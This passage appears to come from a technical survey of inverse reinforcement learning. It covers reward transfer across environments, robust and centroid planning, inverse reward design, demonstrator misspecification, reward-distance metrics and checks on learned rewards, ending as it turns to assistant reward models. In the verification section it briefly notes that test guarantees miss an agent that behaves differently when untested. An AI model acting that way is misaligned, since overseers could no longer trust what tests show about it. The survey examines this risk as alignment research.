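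Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, therefore handles the easier task of estimating how much better one fixed policy is than another under the true reward. This difference is linear in the reward, so convex optimisation can find its largest and smallest values, $M$ and $m$, over the feasible set. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint $(M+m)/2$, which is wrong by at most $(M-m)/2$. It can combine demonstrations with comparisons of trajectories and of whole policies, even when these come from different environments.

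With finite data, Rob-ReL's error is at most $\varepsilon$ above the best achievable worst case. The number of recordings this takes grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and with the fifth power of the episode length. The theorem also requires that some reward satisfy every constraint from the feedback with some slack. This is impossible if a demonstrator is assumed to be exactly optimal, since no reward can make a policy better than optimal, so the engineer has to assume that each demonstrator may be slightly suboptimal.

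Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a three-lane road on which an agent can meet balls, squares and triangles, worth 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to a simulated person. They compared always steering right with always steering left, using six pieces of feedback. The true difference in value was 0.39. Rob-ReL computed a possible range of −0.62 to 1.02 and returned an estimate of 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes zero, so it also shows that the feedback doesn't determine which policy is better.

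### Planning with the average reward

In the centroid paper, Lazzati and Metelli argue that worst-case methods can be too conservative, and instead minimise the average loss over a bounded part of the feasible set. This is much easier to compute because the agent can plan with a single reward, the centroid (average) of that part. The best achievable value under each reward doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so minimising the average loss means maximising the policy's average value, which equals its value under the centroid.

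They derive a formula for the centroid under each of three demonstrator models. Rescaling the rewards and adding a constant, which don't affect the best policy, gives these simple forms:

| Demonstrator | Reward centroid |
|---|---|
| Strictly optimal | 1 for the demonstrated action, 0 for the others |
| Soft-optimal | $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann-rational | $\log\dfrac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)}$ |

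The last two formulas assume that the demonstrator visits every state. For a strictly optimal demonstrator, the algorithm assigns $1/k$ to each of the $k$ actions in any state that the recordings don't cover.

The soft-optimal formula follows from the form of the rewards in the feasible set, each of which is $\lambda\log\pi$ plus a shaping term built from an arbitrary value function $v$. Lazzati and Metelli let the value of every state range over the same interval, centred on zero. The average $v$ is then zero, so the shaping term disappears and only the log-probability term remains.

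The same log-probabilities failed in the two-room example when the doors changed places, but gave the right prediction when a motorway exit closed. The centroid therefore transfers perfectly when actions are removed, but can transfer very badly when the dynamics change. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the AIRL paper had already found errors with this reward in new environments. They defend it as the choice that minimises the average error when nothing else is known.

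That defence depends on how one averages over the rewards. Treating all reward tables with entries between −1 and 1 as equally likely is common, but it favours some policies over others. In one environment with two states and two actions, a policy that should be optimal for a quarter of the rewards is optimal for only a sixth of them when the discount factor is close to 1. Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by limiting the values of states and the advantages of actions instead of the rewards, so that every policy is optimal for an equally large set of rewards.

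However, the agent already knows the demonstrator's policy when it has to choose. Giving every policy an equal share of the rewards doesn't determine how to weight the rewards *within* one policy's share, and the centroid depends only on that weighting. The formula comes from centring $v$ on zero, and the demonstrations give no reason to do so.

For a strictly optimal demonstrator, the centroid rewards repeating what the demonstrator did, even when the reason for doing it no longer applies. The driver at the motorway junction always takes the motorway and then exit A, so both choices get a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0. After exit A closes, the agent still takes the motorway and is then indifferent between exits B and C. Compared with taking the local road, it loses 0.1 in true reward if it takes exit B and 1 if it takes exit C.

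Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. On a grid of 100 squares, they reversed the effects of the arrow actions and varied the starting square and discount factor. The resulting policies closely resembled one designed to match how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. The comparison doesn't measure how much true reward these policies earn.

Estimating the centroid takes few recordings if the demonstrator is strictly optimal, because the algorithm needs to see each visited state only once. With 50 such states, the rarest of which appears in 10% of recordings, about 70 recordings are enough to estimate the centroid exactly with 95% confidence. For a soft-optimal demonstrator in an environment with 50 states and five actions, where the rarest action has a probability of 5%, the bound requires about 31 million recordings to estimate every entry to within 0.1.

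### Treating a written reward as evidence

A reward that someone wrote by hand is ambiguous too, because its author had particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and call it a proxy. They assume that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If the true reward has feature weights $w$, the probability of writing a proxy with weights $\tilde w$ is

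$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each feature an agent trained on the proxy would collect in the training environment, and a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

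$Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. If the training environment contains no lava, no proxy leads an agent to collect any, so the weight that $w$ puts on lava affects neither the exponential nor $Z(w)$. The agent is therefore as uncertain about lava as it was before reading the proxy, even if the designer gave lava a weight of zero in it.

Computing $Z(w)$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either use a sample of proxies or replace the calculation with inverse reinforcement learning. In the second case, the agent works out how it would behave under the proxy in the training environment, then treats that behavior as $\beta$ demonstrations by the designer.

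"Inverse Reward Design" tested this approach in Lavaland, a gridworld where a robot should reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer wrote a proxy reward for training maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 5% lava. The robot sampled rewards the designer might have intended, given the proxy, and chose the route with the highest worst-case total reward across the samples. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the proxy literally.

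The method also helped when two sensors that had matched in training gave different readings for lava, one registering it as the target and the other as grass. The robot went to the target that both sensors registered.

In a harder version, the robot observed each square as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, with no separate feature for lava. The designer's reward was a linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. Inverse reward design still kept the robot away from the lava. All the methods did much worse when the designer instead wrote a reward for the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

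These tests used simulated designers and assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of the features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one, as might happen if the features were the terrain's colour values.

### When caution becomes useless

An agent that maximises its worst-case reward avoids everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* suggests favouring states where the sampled rewards vary little, but this has the same drawback, because the sampled rewards for an unknown treasure vary as much as those for an unknown hazard.

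The delivery robot shows how the rules differ:

| Rule | What the robot does | Loss if $u=-10$ | Loss if $u=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an arbitrary feasible reward, here $u=0$ | Crosses | 9 | 0 |
| Minimise the worst-case loss | Crosses 55% of the time | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| Average, with every $u$ equally likely | Crosses | 9 | 0 |
| Maximise the worst-case reward | Goes round | 0 | 11 |

Minimising the worst-case loss addresses the objection about gold, because a missed opportunity counts as a loss, but it also makes the robot willing to risk the ice. Averaging has the same effect here, since the good and bad possibilities cancel.

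Maximising the worst-case reward has another problem: the result depends on what counts as zero. If the engineer measures every reward relative to the unfamiliar surface, crossing always scores 0 and going round scores anywhere from −11 to 9, so the cautious robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Giving the average features from training zero reward worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps. Giving the starting state zero reward makes the agent stay put when it is very uncertain. The worst-case loss doesn't have this problem because it compares two policies under the same reward, so the reference point cancels.

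Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the main remedy to be asking the designer about whatever the agent is unsure of. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea and allows the true reward to come from a different family than the proxies. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment, combines the evidence from these proxies, and plans with the average reward. If one of those environments contains lava, its proxy provides information about lava, so the agent no longer has to guess. Both remedies need more information from the designer, and without it the engineer has to decide which mistake is worse.

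### How estimation errors carry over

So far we have assumed that the feasible set is known exactly. In practice, the learner estimates it from a limited number of recordings, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow a small margin of error in their definition of transfer. Unlike the ambiguity, the estimation error shrinks as the learner gets more data from the same environment.

Metelli and colleagues worked out how the error spreads when the demonstrator is strictly optimal. For every reward $r$ in the true feasible set, they show that the estimated set contains a reward $\hat r$ with

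$$|r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)|\;\le\;e(s,a)+\gamma\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)v(s')\Big|$$

The first term, $e(s,a)$, is how far action $a$ falls short of the best action if the learner wrongly believes that the demonstrator takes $a$, and zero otherwise. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, one observation there removes this term. The second term comes from errors in the estimated dynamics $\hat P$ and shrinks only gradually.

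In the target, these errors add up along the agent's path. If every entry of the reward is within $e$ of the true one, the transfer loss is at most $2e/(1-\gamma')$, where $\gamma'$ is the target's discount factor. At $\gamma'=0.9$, an error of 0.01 per entry could cause a transfer loss of up to 0.2. However, only errors in states that good target policies visit can add to this loss. Metelli and colleagues' algorithm, TRAVEL, therefore collects more source data about the state-action pairs that matter most in the target. In an environment with six states and ten actions, it reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed.

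These guarantees assume that every reward that fits the source behaviour also fits the demonstrator's best policy in the target. This assumption is false in the two-room example and in every other case where the ambiguity matters, though Metelli and colleagues consider it unavoidable in their setting. Their experiments also used rewards that depend only on the state, which makes transfer easier. In one experiment, an obstacle in a 3-by-3 grid blocked the agent 80% of the time in the source. The learned reward led to an optimal policy at other blocking rates too, while a copied policy did worse the more the rate changed.

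### Solving for the source and the target together

Engineers usually learn the reward first and then use it in the target environment, so any error in the first step carries over into the second. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares this modular approach with a coupled one that does both steps at once.

They study a soft-optimal demonstrator and deal with the ambiguity by fixing the reward of a reference action in advance, as economists do. The source step finds a function $q_1$ that satisfies an equation involving the demonstrator's log-probabilities and the source dynamics. Subtracting the value of $q_1$ for the reference action gives the rewards of the other actions relative to the reference action. The target step uses this reward to find the action values $q_2$.

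With limited data and an imperfect algorithm, neither equation holds exactly. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the amounts by which the two sides of each equation differ. The modular approach makes $b_1$ small, freezes $q_1$, and then makes $b_2$ small. Near the solution, the coupled approach in effect works with a corrected target equation, in which $b_2$ becomes

$$b_2+(I-\Pi_\mu)(I-\gamma_1P_1^{\mu})^{-1}\,b_1$$

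Here $P_1^\mu$ describes the source dynamics when the agent keeps taking the reference action, and $I-\Pi_\mu$ is the subtraction that turns $q_1$ into a reward. If $q_1$ makes an action's reward 0.3 too high, the added term is −0.3, which cancels the error. Hao and colleagues prove that any error left in the source equation then has no first-order effect on $q_2$. In the modular approach, the effect is proportional to the size of the error.

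Errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment affect both approaches. The coupled approach also has to solve a larger problem, so Hao and colleagues don't claim that it is always better. It has no advantage if the modular approach can solve its source equation exactly.

They compared the two in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. The target differed from the source in its dynamics, discount factor and temperature (the weight on the entropy bonus). The reference action was to give no treatment. They used 25,000 episodes of target data and as few as 2,500 demonstrations from the source, each with 20 steps. The table shows results with 2,500 demonstrations, averaged over ten datasets and ten training runs on each.

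| Target temperature | Squared error in state values, modular | The same, coupled | Transfer loss, modular | The same, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.74 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.33 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 | 2.87 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

Coupling reduced the error in predicted values by around 90%, but it reduced the transfer loss by only 1% to 4%. The modular approach gave very inaccurate predictions of how well its treatments would work, but the treatments were nearly as good as those chosen with coupling. Coupling is therefore most useful for predicting outcomes, for instance to decide whether to deploy the policy. One coupled variant predicted values about equally well even though its reward was much less accurate, with a squared error of 18.6 compared with 5.6 for the modular approach.

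The experiment doesn't test what happens if the fixed reward for no treatment is wrong. In that case both approaches would converge on the same wrong reward as the data grew.

### Choosing a method

The rank test for transfer is a good place to start. If it passes and its assumptions are credible, any feasible reward can be used, and effort should go into reducing estimation error. TRAVEL helps if the engineer can choose where to sample. The coupled approach helps if demonstrations are scarce, target data are plentiful and the source equation is hard to solve accurately.

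If the test fails and the agent could do irreversible harm, it makes sense to maximise the worst-case reward, as long as a safe fallback exists and serves as the reference point. A robot that can stop and call its operator loses little by being cautious. If doing nothing is also harmful, as it can be in medicine, the worst-case loss is a better criterion because it includes missed benefits. If the choice is between two candidate policies, Rob-ReL can show whether the feedback supports either one.

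Averaging suits repeated, low-stakes decisions, where occasional losses are tolerable, if the engineer knows which rewards are plausible. Without that knowledge, the closed-form centroid is a reasonable choice when the new environment only removes some of a soft-optimal demonstrator's actions, but a poor one when the same action now leads to different states.

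## Checking the learned reward and the assumptions behind it

A learned reward can fit every recording and still be wrong because the learning method relies on false assumptions about the demonstrator. An engineer therefore has to check those assumptions as well as the reward.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Skalse and Abate worked out which mistaken assumptions about the demonstrator are harmless in the source environment, given unlimited data. They count a mistake as harmless if the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies the same way.

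A wrong temperature meets both standards, because it only changes the scale of the learned reward. But the scale matters if the engineer later adds a known amount to the reward. If the learner assumes half the true temperature, the learned reward is half as large as it should be, so a subsidy of 0.9 counts for twice as much as it should.

The soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models can assume the wrong temperature and still preserve the full ranking of policies, but any other error about the demonstrator can change it. If only the best policies matter, the Boltzmann-rational model works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

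The soft-optimal model is less robust to misspecification. If the local road is worth 1.7 and the exits at the motorway junction are worth 2, 1 and 0, a Boltzmann-rational driver compares 1.7 with $0.9\times2=1.8$ and takes the motorway 52% of the time. A learner that assumes soft optimality estimates the driver's value for the junction as 2.41, because the entropy bonus rewards having three exits to choose from. The motorway would then be worth 2.17, and the learner can fit the nearly even split only by raising the local road's reward to 2.07. With this learned reward, an agent that makes no mistakes takes the local road, although the motorway is actually better by 0.1.

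Skalse and Abate showed in their earlier paper that the strict-optimality model tolerates no mistakes. The model assumes that the observed actions are exactly the best ones, so if the demonstrator does anything else, the learner infers the wrong set of best policies.

### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

Mistakes about the discount factor or the dynamics can be much worse, even before any transfer. In the two-room example, suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.89. A reward of 100 for choosing "left" and about −111.3 for being in L fits the behaviour perfectly under the wrong assumption, because "left" is then worth $100-0.89\times111.3$, or about 0.9. With the correct discount factor, "left" is worth about −0.2, so the agent goes right in the same environment where the demonstrator preferred left.

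Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the learned reward at least 0.5 away from the true one on their scale from 0 to 1. This holds for any behavioural model in which reward shaping doesn't affect behaviour, provided that the agent's actions make some difference to where it goes. An equally small error in the dynamics can have the same effect if redistributing reward over next states doesn't affect behaviour. In all three standard models, neither shaping nor redistribution affects behaviour.

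In this example, it helps to limit what the learner can return. If every entry must lie between −10 and 10, assuming 0.89 instead of 0.9 can't change which door the agent chooses. Assuming that the true reward is reasonable isn't enough by itself, because nearly every true reward has a harmful counterpart that the learner could return instead.

These mistakes are likely in practice. Skalse and Abate note that people seem to discount hyperbolically, which no single discount factor can reproduce. Demonstrators also act on what they believe about the dynamics, which may be false. Someone who mistakenly thinks the doors have changed places will usually go right, and an observer who knows where the doors lead will wrongly conclude that this person prefers room R.

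Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the learned reward. A demonstrator who values L at 0.01 goes left 50.2% of the time, and one who values it at −0.01 goes left 49.8%. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous model of the demonstrator has this weakness, but the proof relies on rewards close to zero, which an engineer can rule out if they know that the demonstrator cares about the outcome.

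### Bounds that grow with the demonstrator's mistakes

Other results are more reassuring. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow the behaviour of each of $K$ demonstrators to differ in value from soft-optimal behaviour by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$. This has to hold under every reward the learner considers, not only the true one. Their bound on the transfer loss for two source environments then becomes

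$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon+2K\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

The extra term grows only in proportion to the demonstrators' mistakes, but the bound still multiplies it by the enormous constant $1/(\eta\sigma)$.

Villin and colleagues avoid this factor by assuming that the demonstrator is soft-optimal for a reward slightly different from the true one, and that this same reward explains the behaviour in every available environment. Up to constant factors, the transfer loss is then at most the usual statistical error plus the demonstrator's shortfall under the true reward. If the demonstrator is wrong only about the temperature, this shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 10% error causes about a quarter of the shortfall that a 20% error does.

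The theorem applies only if the two rewards are extremely close. With the experiments' 100-step episodes and $\lambda=0.05$, the weights may differ by at most about 0.000005, except in directions that no available environment reveals. The theorem explains why small mistakes need not be disastrous, but it doesn't cover a typical human demonstrator.

These bounds don't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems, because the bounds assume that one nearby reward explains the behaviour and limit the size of the rewards. A second environment can also make a wrong discount factor less harmful. If the observer sees behaviour with both arrangements of the doors but assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, the equations give no preference for either door and make L worth 1.01 more than R, an error of only 1%. In longer tasks, the same mistake would distort distant rewards more than near ones,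 and possibly no single reward would fit.

### Whether the person wants the same thing everywhere

All the methods that combine environments assume the true reward is the same in each. This assumption can fail even if the same person acts in every environment. For example, a driver may treat a rented van less gently than their own, or care more about punctuality in a city where everyone else is punctual.

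Suppose the right-hand door sticks in the house where the doors have been swapped, which costs the demonstrator 0.5. The log-odds of going right there fall from 0.9 to 0.4. An observer who assumes a common reward now solves

$$x+0.9y=0.9,\qquad -x+0.9y=0.4$$

where $x$ is the preference for the left-hand door and $y$ is how much more L is worth than R. The solution is $x=0.25$ and $y=0.72$. This reward fits both sets of recordings perfectly, although the true preference for the left-hand door is 0 in one house and 0.5 in the other.

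The observer can detect the mistake using recordings from a third house that were not used to fit the reward. Suppose that in this house "left" leads to L 25% of the time, "right" leads to L 75% of the time, and neither door sticks. The learned reward predicts that the demonstrator chooses "right" 52% of the time, but the demonstrator actually does so 61% of the time. This mismatch shows that some assumption is false, but not which one, because a wrong temperature in the second house could produce the same error.

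An engineer could instead make the premise true by including whether a door sticks in the state. But the two houses would then have different states, and behaviour in one would reveal less about the rewards in the other. In their work on repeated tasks, Amin and colleagues relax the premise only for the part of the reward that the agent already knows.

### Separating values from irrationality

Every model of the demonstrator is somewhat wrong, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the model cannot be learned from behaviour along with the reward without further assumptions.

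A person can be described by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, and many pairs of planner and reward produce it. The person might be perfectly rational and value each observed action for its own sake. They might be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the action they value least, and have the opposite reward. Or they might have no preferences and follow a fixed routine.

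In the two-room example, a demonstrator who likes L and makes occasional mistakes goes left 71% of the time. A demonstrator who dislikes L but chooses worse actions more often than better ones, following the same formula with the signs reversed, also goes left 71% of the time. The two behave identically after the doors change places and in every other environment, so observing them in more environments can't distinguish them. An agent that adopts the wrong reward will do the opposite of what the person wants.

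Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do in such cases, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by measuring the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that produces the simplest pair that explains the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to apply the planner to the reward, which gives the person's policy, and a few more to turn that policy into one of the degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a correct account of someone's values and biases would be considerably more complex than either.

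One weakness of the argument is that "slightly" means up to a constant that depends on the programming language. The theorem doesn't prove that a learner would prefer a degenerate pair to the true one. Only the informal part of the argument supports that claim.

A more practical reply is to add assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and say that simple normative assumptions would help. These are assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which we can't get from observing behaviour. Even the weak assumption that people take their best action more often than any other rules out the anti-rational explanation, and under it the Boltzmann model finds the best policies in the source environment.

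Researchers have also tried to model human biases directly or learn them separately. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues found large errors in the learned reward when the model of the demonstrator was wrong, and smaller errors when it was more accurate. Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in two steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties. Engineers have to assume something about how people's choices relate to their values, so it is best to state that assumption openly and look for evidence other than behaviour, such as what people say they regret.

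### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the engineer has a reference reward, such as the true reward in a benchmark or a second learned reward, the simplest way to compare the learned reward with it is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can make a good reward look bad if the training algorithm fails, or a bad reward look good if it happens to give the right behaviour in the test environment. At the motorway junction, for instance, ranking exits B and C in the wrong order makes no difference until exit A closes.

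Their alternative, EPIC, compares the rewards directly. It first removes any potential shaping by replacing each reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where the engineer draws the states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ independently from distributions chosen in advance. If shaping has lowered all the rewards for leaving $s$, the second term in the brackets adds the same amount back. The first term does the same for the state the agent enters, and the last removes any constant.

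EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and returns $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

EPIC makes no use of the dynamics, so it may evaluate a reward on transitions that could never happen, such as a car jumping across town in one step. This is deliberate, because a transition that is impossible in the source may be possible in the target. But a neural network can return almost anything for inputs unlike its training data. Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed DARD, which draws the next states from the environment's dynamics:

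$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a state the agent might reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one it might reach from $s'$. The second step is the same as in EPIC.

Both methods remove shaping but not redistribution over next states. They can therefore report a large distance between two rewards that lead to the same behaviour under the current dynamics. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that removes both. One version picks any policy $\pi$, calculates its value $V^\pi$ under each reward, and replaces the reward with

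$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]-V^\pi(s)$$

This is how much better it is to take action $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. It then divides each result by its size, so that scale doesn't matter, and measures the remaining difference:

$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\left\lVert\frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert}\right\rVert$$

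An adjusted reward that is zero everywhere stays at zero. A STARC distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies the same way under the dynamics and discount factor used in the calculation.

The next table compares two learned rewards from the two-room example with the true reward. For EPIC, the end of the episode counts as a fourth state, and all states and actions have equal weight. For DARD, the correlation covers only transitions that can occur.

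| Learned reward | EPIC, either set of doors | DARD and STARC, original doors | DARD and STARC, after the swap | Transfer loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c=0.4$ | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c=1$ | 0.78 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

EPIC gives some warning about the second reward without any information about the new doors. DARD and STARC give a clear warning if the engineer uses the target dynamics, but none with the source dynamics. An engineer who knows the target dynamics should therefore use them. The engineer can also compare two rewards that fit the source equally well. If the distance between them is near zero under the source dynamics but large under the target dynamics, the remaining ambiguity matters for transfer.

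### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the best policy for $R_B$ when the true reward is $R_A$, its loss is at most

$$\frac{16K\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

This bound applies to any dynamics, provided that at every step the best policy for either reward makes each transition at most $K$ times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. An engineer can use it for an environment that doesn't exist yet, but the bound is loose. On a grid of 100 squares with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, $K$ can be as high as 40,000 if the coverage distribution weights all conceivable transitions equally. The bound is then 6.4 million times the product of the distance and the size of the true reward. Including only the 400 transitions possible on a deterministic grid reduces the factor to 64,000, but the guarantee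 no longer covers target environments where other transitions can occur.

Skalse and colleagues object that this bound covers only optimal policies, whereas training often stops before reaching the optimum. The bound also doesn't scale the loss by the gap between the best and worst policies, though losing 1 point matters much more when that gap is 2 points than when it is 1,000. When they measure loss as a share of this gap and include all policies, EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. STARC gives both, so a small STARC distance is necessary as well as sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

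| Distance | Differences it ignores | Uses the dynamics | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping and scale | No | Upper bound on the loss of optimal policies, in any environment that the coverage distribution covers |
| DARD | Shaping and scale | Yes | None |
| STARC | Shaping, scale and redistribution | Yes | Upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss of any policy, for one environment |

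No distance between rewards could give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a target environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does, so optimizing even a very wrong reward causes no regret.

### How well the distances predict behaviour

In experiments by Gleave and colleagues, policies trained on rewards with a low EPIC distance from the true reward performed well, including in an altered environment. EPIC gave similar results across a range of coverage distributions, while two simpler distances were more sensitive to the choice of distribution.

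Wulfe and colleagues found that EPIC was less reliable for learned rewards in simulated physical tasks, where many of the transitions it evaluates are physically impossible. DARD better predicted how well policies trained on those rewards performed, but it is designed for small changes in dynamics, so it is less useful than EPIC for transfer. Skalse and colleagues report that STARC distances can follow the worst-case loss much more closely than EPIC or DARD. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the problem that the averages in these methods become unreliable when the engineer has samples of only a few transitions.

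Outside benchmarks, the true reward is usually unavailable. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, because a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. Similarity is weak evidence if all the methods used recordings from the same source. They may have resolved the ambiguity the same way, for example by treating the demonstrator as myopic, and so produced the same wrong reward.

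### Training a new policy on the learned reward

Retraining is still worthwhile if the engineer does it in more than one environment. It should start from an untrained policy, because a policy that already imitates the demonstrator may behave well regardless of the reward.

If the new policy behaves badly in the source environment, the engineer can find out why by scoring both it and the demonstrator with the learned reward. If the policy scores lower than the demonstrator, the training algorithm has failed to maximize the reward. If it scores higher despite behaving worse, the reward is wrong.

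Good behaviour in the source environment is weak evidence that a learned reward will transfer, so the next step is to alter the environment in ways that could expose a wrong reward. For example, the engineer can block the usual route, remove the demonstrator's favourite action or change where an action leads. People can then rate the agent's behaviour, or a demonstrator can act in the altered environment so that the engineer can compare the agent's behaviour with the demonstrator's.

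The engineer can also change the learned reward in ways that should not affect the policy trained in the source, such as adding a shaping term averaged over the source dynamics. If that policy changes noticeably, the training algorithm is unreliable. If only the target policy changes, the recordings don't determine what to do in the target. Rerunning the learning algorithm from a different initial reward is a similar test, and would have exposed the problem that arose in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's wind experiment when the two sources were too alike. The process is also worth repeating with other plausible discount factors.

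Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose a more systematic check, which they compare to a driving test. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each of the person's clear preferences rules out all weights that imply the opposite. Many of these constraints are redundant, so a short list of questions can be enough to check whether an agent's reward leads to the behaviour the person wants. Under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions covers infinitely many environments.

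In the earlier example of the driver who avoids schools, one good test is to have the agent choose between a road with a school and one traffic light and a road with no school and four lights. An agent that learned to avoid traffic lights wrongly chooses the road with the school. But the test can't include schools if nobody thought to list them as a feature. The exact guarantees also assume that the agent acts rationally on a single reward, so they don't cover an agent that behaves differently when it isn't being tested.

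### Low average error can hide a large loss

Another common check is to measure the learned reward's average error on data that the learner hasn't seen. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove that a low enough average error guarantees that the resulting policy loses little true reward. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a learned reward passes the check and still produces a very bad policy. This happens because training a policy changes which situations occur.

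Suppose the delivery robot must either cross an unfamiliar surface or go round it for a reward of −1. The surface is ice, which has a true reward of −10 and makes up 0.1% of the test data. If the learned reward is 0 for ice and correct everywhere else, its average error is only 0.01, but the robot crosses the ice on every trip and gets 9 less reward each time than it would by going round. Here, an average error below 0.009 would rule out the mistake, because the robot crosses only if the learned reward for ice is too high by at least 9. If ice were ten times rarer in the data, the average error would have to be below 0.0009.

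Keeping the new policy close to an existing one limits how much the visited situations change, but Fluri and colleagues show that the problem can persist. The engineer should therefore also measure the learned reward's error on situations the *trained* policy visits, and collect new judgements there.

### Warning signs

Any of the following is a reason to investigate before using a learned reward in a new environment:

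- No single reward fits the recordings from all the source environments, or the reward that fits them predicts behaviour in another environment badly.
- The target policy changes when the engineer reruns the learning algorithm, picks a different reference action or slightly adjusts the assumed discount factor.
- The learned reward has very large entries that almost cancel each other in the source.
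- The learned reward attaches value to particular actions where a preference for their results would be a more natural explanation.
- Two rewards that fit the source equally well are far apart under the target dynamics.
- The trained policy scores higher than the demonstrator under the learned reward, but people think it behaves worse.
- The trained policy often visits situations that were rare or absent in the training data.
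- The agent behaves well until its best option disappears, and then picks one of the worst.
- The main evidence for the reward is that several methods agree, but they all used the same recordings and assumptions.

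## Applying the results to reward models and AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants use learned rewards on a large scale. They show people two replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a neural network, called the reward model, to predict the answers. They then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Developers may later use the same reward model for longer conversations, for an assistant with new tools, or to train a different assistant. Each of these uses raises the question of whether the learned reward transfers to the new setting.

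### What comparisons of replies leave open

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to train a reward model. A language model that can already follow instructions writes two replies to a prompt $x$, and a person picks one. The reward model often starts as a copy of that model, with an extra layer that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ for reply $y$. Training assumes the model of noisy comparisons given earlier for whole trajectories, with $r(x,y)$ in place of $\beta G$, and adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The predicted probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 imply that people choose the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 101.

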